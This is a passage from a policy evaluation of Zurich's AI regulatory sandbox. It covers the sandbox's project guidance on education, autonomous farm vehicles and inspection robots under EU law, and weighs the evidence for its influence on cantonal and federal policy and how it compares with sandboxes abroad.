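In the education project with the company Herby Vision, pupils used a smartphone to scan handwritten maths and spelling exercises, and software corrected them. The Innovation Sandbox for AI's *Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2023) sets out the data protection and copyright rules for this use. The guidelines are mainly for AI providers, but school officials can also use them.

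The reports are based on the law for a state school in the Canton of Zurich. As a public body, such a school comes under the cantonal data protection law and, like a public hospital, generally cannot rely on consent in place of a legal basis. Copyright also matters because a scan may contain an exercise from a published workbook as well as the pupil's answer, and permission to handle the pupil's data does not cover copying the exercise.

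Other cantons have similar laws but apply them differently. A company that has settled these questions with a school in Zurich still has to check local practice before selling to a school in another canton. This is a burden for a small firm because each canton runs its own school system.

### Tractors and mowers that cross a road

Swiss road traffic law applies to motor vehicles on public roads, whatever they were built for. A self-driving tractor can work in a closed field without entering public traffic, but it needs permission to cross a public road to another field, and the law has traditionally assumed that a driver is in control. A robotic mower crossing a public road between two lawns can raise the same problem.

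The sandbox's July 2023 guidelines for manufacturers cover technical standards, admission to public roads and data protection. According to the Canton of Zurich, converting an existing farm vehicle to drive itself may require a full new certification. A firm that hopes to avoid the approval process by selling conversion kits could therefore need a separate certification for each type of tractor. The canton cites this as a reason to examine the law before developing a product.

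The law on automated driving has changed since then. An ordinance in force since 1 March 2025 allows drivers to hand over control to an approved system on motorways and permits driverless parking in designated car parks. It also allows driverless vehicles on officially approved routes if an operator monitors them remotely. The rule on approved routes comes closest to the tractor's situation, but approval and monitoring are a lot of work for a short crossing. The 2023 guidelines alone are not a reliable basis for manufacturers seeking road admission.

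### Inspection robots and EU law

ANYbotics makes walking robots that inspect industrial sites, including places dangerous for people. The company wanted to know what it must do to sell them in the EU. The Canton of Zurich's analysis, published in November 2025, covers the EU AI Act, the Machinery Regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Data Act.

The robot is a machine, so the Machinery Regulation applies to it as a whole. Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the regulation requires an outside body to check certain safety functions that use machine learning. Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, AI in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs an outside check. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity or water supply.

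The classification therefore depends mainly on what the AI does. Software that reads a gauge for a routine report would probably not be a safety component. Software that keeps the robot from hitting a worker might be one, and so might the gauge-reading software if a power company relied on it to prevent an accident. The manufacturer has to define each function and its intended use before classifying the robot.

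The project team also tried out a platform from Modulos that helps firms manage their AI, and prepared an example of how to apply ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management. The team worked with authorities in Germany and Liechtenstein, which was the sandbox's first cross-border cooperation. The Canton of Zurich describes the changing EU rules and the overlap between the two main laws as a particular challenge.

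Those rules changed again eight months after the report. An amendment to the EU AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Machinery Regulation is due to apply from January 2027, so robot makers have to prepare for it first. Because the amendment changed other parts of the act too, they should check the 2025 classification against the current text.

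### How much weight do the answers carry?

The answers are only guidance, because the Office for Economy does not supervise compliance with any of the laws involved. In the medical report, the Canton of Zurich states that the contents are not legally binding, do not represent the official position of any public institution and create no liability. The federal and cantonal data protection authorities, Swissmedic, authorities in EU countries and courts can each reach a different conclusion.

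This matters little where the guidance repeats a clear rule, such as a public hospital's duty to submit an AI project for a prior check, but more where the law is open to interpretation. One open question is whether a cloud company's employees can count as a doctor's auxiliaries. Another is how to classify medical software built on language models. The canton expects the first official guidelines and court judgments on that classification to take a few more years. An AI provider whose product depends on either question still needs its own legal advice and, where possible, an answer from the responsible authority.

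## Has the sandbox changed practice or policy, and how good is the evidence?

In its report on the second round, the Canton of Zurich credits the sandbox with effects well beyond the ten projects. It writes that the results contributed to federal AI policy, a cantonal funding decision and a cantonal government answer on building permits, and that other countries now see the sandbox as a model. The documents behind these claims support those about the funding decision and building permits fairly well, but those about federal policy and other countries much less.

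### The 2025 decision to strengthen the AI hub

On 9 April 2025 the cantonal government approved 2.9 million francs to strengthen Zurich as a location for AI. *Stärkung des KI-Standorts Zürich, neue Ausgabe* (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, 2025), the text of the decision, divides the money among four measures, with the amounts given below in thousands of francs.

| Measure | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Total |
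|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for AI start-ups | 150 | 200 | 200 | 150 | 700 |
| Networks to help smaller firms use AI | 200 | 300 | 300 | 250 | 1,050 |
| The sandbox | 200 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 950 |
| Public dialogue on AI | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 600 | 800 | 800 | 700 | 2,900 |

The Zurich Metropolitan Area Association had contributed 125,000 francs a year, while the canton paid the programme lead. The sandbox's budget therefore doubles from 2027, although the canton may spend part of the new money on temporary staff. If the association paid from the start of 2022, its contributions averaged about 56,000 francs for each of the ten completed projects. That figure excludes the canton's staff and the participants' own work.

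The government writes that it wants to use the experience from the sandbox to build up the other measures, so the canton's claim of influence is fair. But it also gives reasons for them that have little to do with the sandbox: local start-ups struggle to grow, smaller firms use less AI than the European average, and other cantons are spending money too. Vaud, for example, is giving 7.5 million francs to a data science centre.

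However, the decision is weak evidence that the sandbox works. The Economic Directorate, which includes the Office for Economy, proposed it, so the decision's praise for the sandbox probably comes from the people responsible for the programme. The second round also cannot have contributed much to the decision, because its first project report came out seven months later.

The government plans to assess the effects of all four measures by the end of 2028, before it decides how to continue from 2030. It expects early successes with start-ups, partnerships and AI use in smaller firms, but the decision sets no numerical targets and names no evaluator. From 2030, the government wants partners from business and other institutions to pay most of the operating costs.

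### The answer on building permits

In January 2024, Sonja Rueff-Frenkel and other members of the cantonal parliament asked the government how AI could relieve building authorities and speed up permits, and whether the law would have to change. The government adopted its answer, decision 325/2026, on 25 March 2026. According to the minutes (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, *Postulat*, 2026), the Building Directorate submitted it. The answer is better evidence of influence than the 2025 decision because a different part of the administration chose to use the sandbox's work, although the directorate and the sandbox team had coordinated closely during the project.

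In *Beschluss des Kantonsrates zum Postulat KR-Nr. 40/2024 betreffend KI im Baubewilligungsverfahren* (2026), the cantonal government (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich) adopts the sandbox's main conclusions, including its preference for fixed rules where the logic is clear. The government gives more space to the FHNW study, which covered the whole building-permit procedure and identified 15 areas for action, while the sandbox project tested one stage.

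The government writes that neither study gives a concrete answer on whether the law has to change. This is a notable gap for a programme whose first aim is legal learning. The sandbox team had explained what an authority may do with AI under current law, which helps municipalities but does not show parliament what to amend. The government wants to examine the legal questions in more depth before introducing any particular measure.

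The answer has not yet changed how anyone handles a building application. The responsible offices will first examine and prioritise the results, then decide whether and how to implement them. The government calls trials with selected municipalities "conceivable", which is less definite than the plan Immo-Invest reported. It also warns against overloading staff who are busy introducing the compulsory online platform.

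The sandbox seems to have a smaller role in the canton's rules for its own use of AI. In February 2026 the cantonal parliament asked the government to develop governance for AI in the canton. In a later decision, the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich (2026) says that a separate project, SynerKI, lays important groundwork for this.

### Federal policy

The canton's claims about federal policy go further than the documents it cites. It writes that the Federal Council's decision on AI regulation "established sandboxes as an instrument for promoting innovation", and links to a February 2025 overview of regulatory options by BAKOM, the Federal Office of Communications. BAKOM concludes only that the government could examine regulatory sandboxes as a new way to promote innovation. It mentions the Zurich sandbox as an example because Educa, a specialist agency for education, works with the sandbox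 on AI projects.

BAKOM also describes a somewhat different kind of sandbox, meant for carrying out approved projects that are partly exempt from the law. The Zurich sandbox exempts no projects, so a federal sandbox of this kind would not simply extend the Zurich model. BAKOM adds that sandboxes can give selected companies an unfair market advantage and may offer lawmakers only limited help. As of late October 2026, the federal government was still preparing its binding measures on AI, so it is too early to credit the Zurich sandbox with a change in federal law.

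The canton also writes that the sandbox provided a basis for postulate 24.3140, in which Matthias Michel, a member of the Council of States, called for an innovative environment for testing and promoting AI. A postulate asks the government to examine a question and report back, but does not require it to propose a law. According to BAKOM, the report was due by mid-2026 and would cover funding for important AI applications and access to the EU's Digital Europe programme. A federal statement in datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)* says that Switzerland's position and any need for action are under examination.

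The sandbox plausibly encouraged Michel's request, since it had already been testing AI for two years. But the canton does not quote Michel or explain the connection. The planned report also seems to be mostly about money, which the sandbox does not give participants.

### Sandboxes abroad

The Datasphere Initiative, a data governance non-profit, has counted 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries. The Zurich sandbox's design differs in important ways from the regulatory sandboxes that the EU AI Act requires member states to set up.

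An authority with powers under the act is responsible for each EU sandbox. In the version adopted in 2024, a company can receive an exit report that helps it demonstrate compliance. If it follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it is protected from administrative fines under the act, though it remains liable for damage. Under strict conditions, it may develop certain systems in the public interest using personal data collected for another purpose. The Office for Economy cannot offer any of this, so ANYbotics received a legal analysis in Zurich but no protection from fines under the act.

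A report on AI sandboxes by the German state of Hessen (2026) lists the core tasks as regulatory learning, testing and promoting innovation, and the Zurich team does all three. Hessen also points out that German law already contains experimentation clauses, unlike the Swiss law the founders had to work with.

The sandbox team has regular contact with its counterparts. It met seven European sandbox operators in January 2024, and the International AI Sandbox Forum took place on 30 September 2026. The canton's business promotion division and the Datasphere Initiative published the forum's report that November, according to the canton's web page for the programme. Lukas Willi, the sandbox's project lead, is one of the report's two authors.

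These meetings show that other operators are interested in exchanging experience, but not that anyone has copied the Zurich design. The canton's report on the second round names no foreign sandbox that has done so. At the start, the founders learned more from foreign operators than those operators learned from them.

### How far the evidence goes

Most of the evidence comes from the office that runs the programme. Von Thiessen and Willi, who lead it, assessed their own work in the report on the second round. Seven outside experts supported them, but two came from the German and Liechtenstein authorities that had cooperated on the inspection robots. People who know the projects well can catch mistakes, but the report is not an independent evaluation.

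The canton's own documents also differ on how many AI applications it tested. In a June 2026 press release, the canton writes that it tested five under real conditions in the second round. The final report, published a month earlier, lists only three such tests and describes the other two projects, on medical documentation and inspection robots, as legal analyses. The final report is more credible because it explains why those two tests could not take place.

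Even the figure of three relies on a loose reading of the canton's definition of real-world testing, which is evaluating a system under real operating conditions, with actual data, processes and organisations. The bridge project fits this definition best, since its sensors measured real trains. The building permit team used real applications, but its prototype was not part of the official procedure.

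The best evidence of changed practice is that Frauenfeld still uses the parking system and that several cantons use the register translation. Both are lasting uses by public bodies, and in principle an outsider could check them. The sandbox's contribution is less clear. The parking technology was already mature, so Frauenfeld might have introduced it anyway, perhaps later or with weaker data protection.

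The canton claims a broader effect for the medical guidelines, writing that they quickly became a reference in the health system and that their use in pilots and wider roll-outs shows that providers are putting them into practice. But it names no hospital that changed its plans because of them, and several hospitals were piloting the tools the guidelines cover before the project began. The canton also cites thousands of report downloads, media interviews and the Digital Economy Award 2025 in the government category. These show that the sandbox attracts attention, which matters for a programme that publishes guidance, but download counts do not show whether firms avoided legal mistakes.

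The evaluation planned for 2028 could answer some of these questions. There were 57 applications for eight places, so an evaluator could compare the chosen applicants with many rejected ones. Both groups could be asked two years later whether their product is in use, what legal advice they paid for and whether they found a public partner. Because the steering committee picks the stronger projects, the fairest comparison would be with those that narrowly missed selection, which the evaluator could identify from the committee's ratings.

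### What the team would change

The canton concedes that the sandbox takes staff time, has gaps between calls and is limited by existing law. It also concedes that losing a single project matters a great deal, because each round has only a few.

The Canton of Zurich proposes three levels of help to reach more firms. Firms with simple questions would use self-service material, those with harder questions would go to a regulatory help desk, and only the most demanding cases would become full projects. This seems sensible, since a help desk could have done some of the work on the two legal analyses, although the medical project probably needed the full team because it involved so many areas of law.

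The canton also wants to admit projects continuously and hold calls on particular themes, such as finance, so that related projects can share work. The third round began with a single open call, so it does not yet follow this model. The canton also proposes an international summit of sandbox operators, and a similar forum was held four months after the report. It further suggests thematic handbooks, a chatbot for finding results, an international database of projects and more dialogue with the public and non-governmental organisations.

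Testing beyond existing law is the hardest proposal to carry out, because the canton cannot suspend federal rules on medical devices or road traffic. Federal lawmakers would have to create the exemptions. There is a Swiss precedent in electricity supply, where BAKOM notes that sandbox projects are already possible and may use AI.

### Who should run it?

The Office for Economy's job is to make Zurich attractive to companies, which gives it an interest in concluding that AI needs few new rules. The canton leans this way, arguing that existing law already addresses many of the main issues and that AI-specific rules should add to it only in targeted ways, especially where AI affects fundamental rights. The sandbox projects are a weak test of this view because they show whether a firm can comply with current law, but not whether that law protects patients, pupils or drivers well enough.

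The choice of projects could also favour business. The two published lists of steering committee members include public offices, universities and an IT industry association, but no data protection authority or civil society organisation. Selected firms get free legal analysis, contact with public bodies and publicity, so BAKOM's worry about unfair advantages applies to some extent even without legal exemptions. However, publishing the results lets competitors use much of the legal work.

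The team argues for a coordinating body because no single regulator could have answered all the questions in some projects, such as the medical one. Firms may also speak more openly to an office that cannot penalise them.

The legal guidance shows little sign of bias towards business. The sandbox team's advice to public hospitals on US clouds was stricter than the canton's later cloud strategy, and in the building permit project the team advised against generative AI where simpler methods would be enough. The office's promotional role is more visible in how it describes the programme's success, as with the five tests in the press release.

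On balance, the current arrangement is reasonable as long as every project stays within the law and regulators keep their powers. It would be harder to defend if the sandbox began testing uses that are now illegal, because a promotion office would be helping companies work outside rules meant to protect the public. The canton asks for strict supervision of such tests but does not say who should provide it. The regulator responsible for the suspended rule would be the natural supervisor, while the Office for Economy would recruit partners and coordinate the work.
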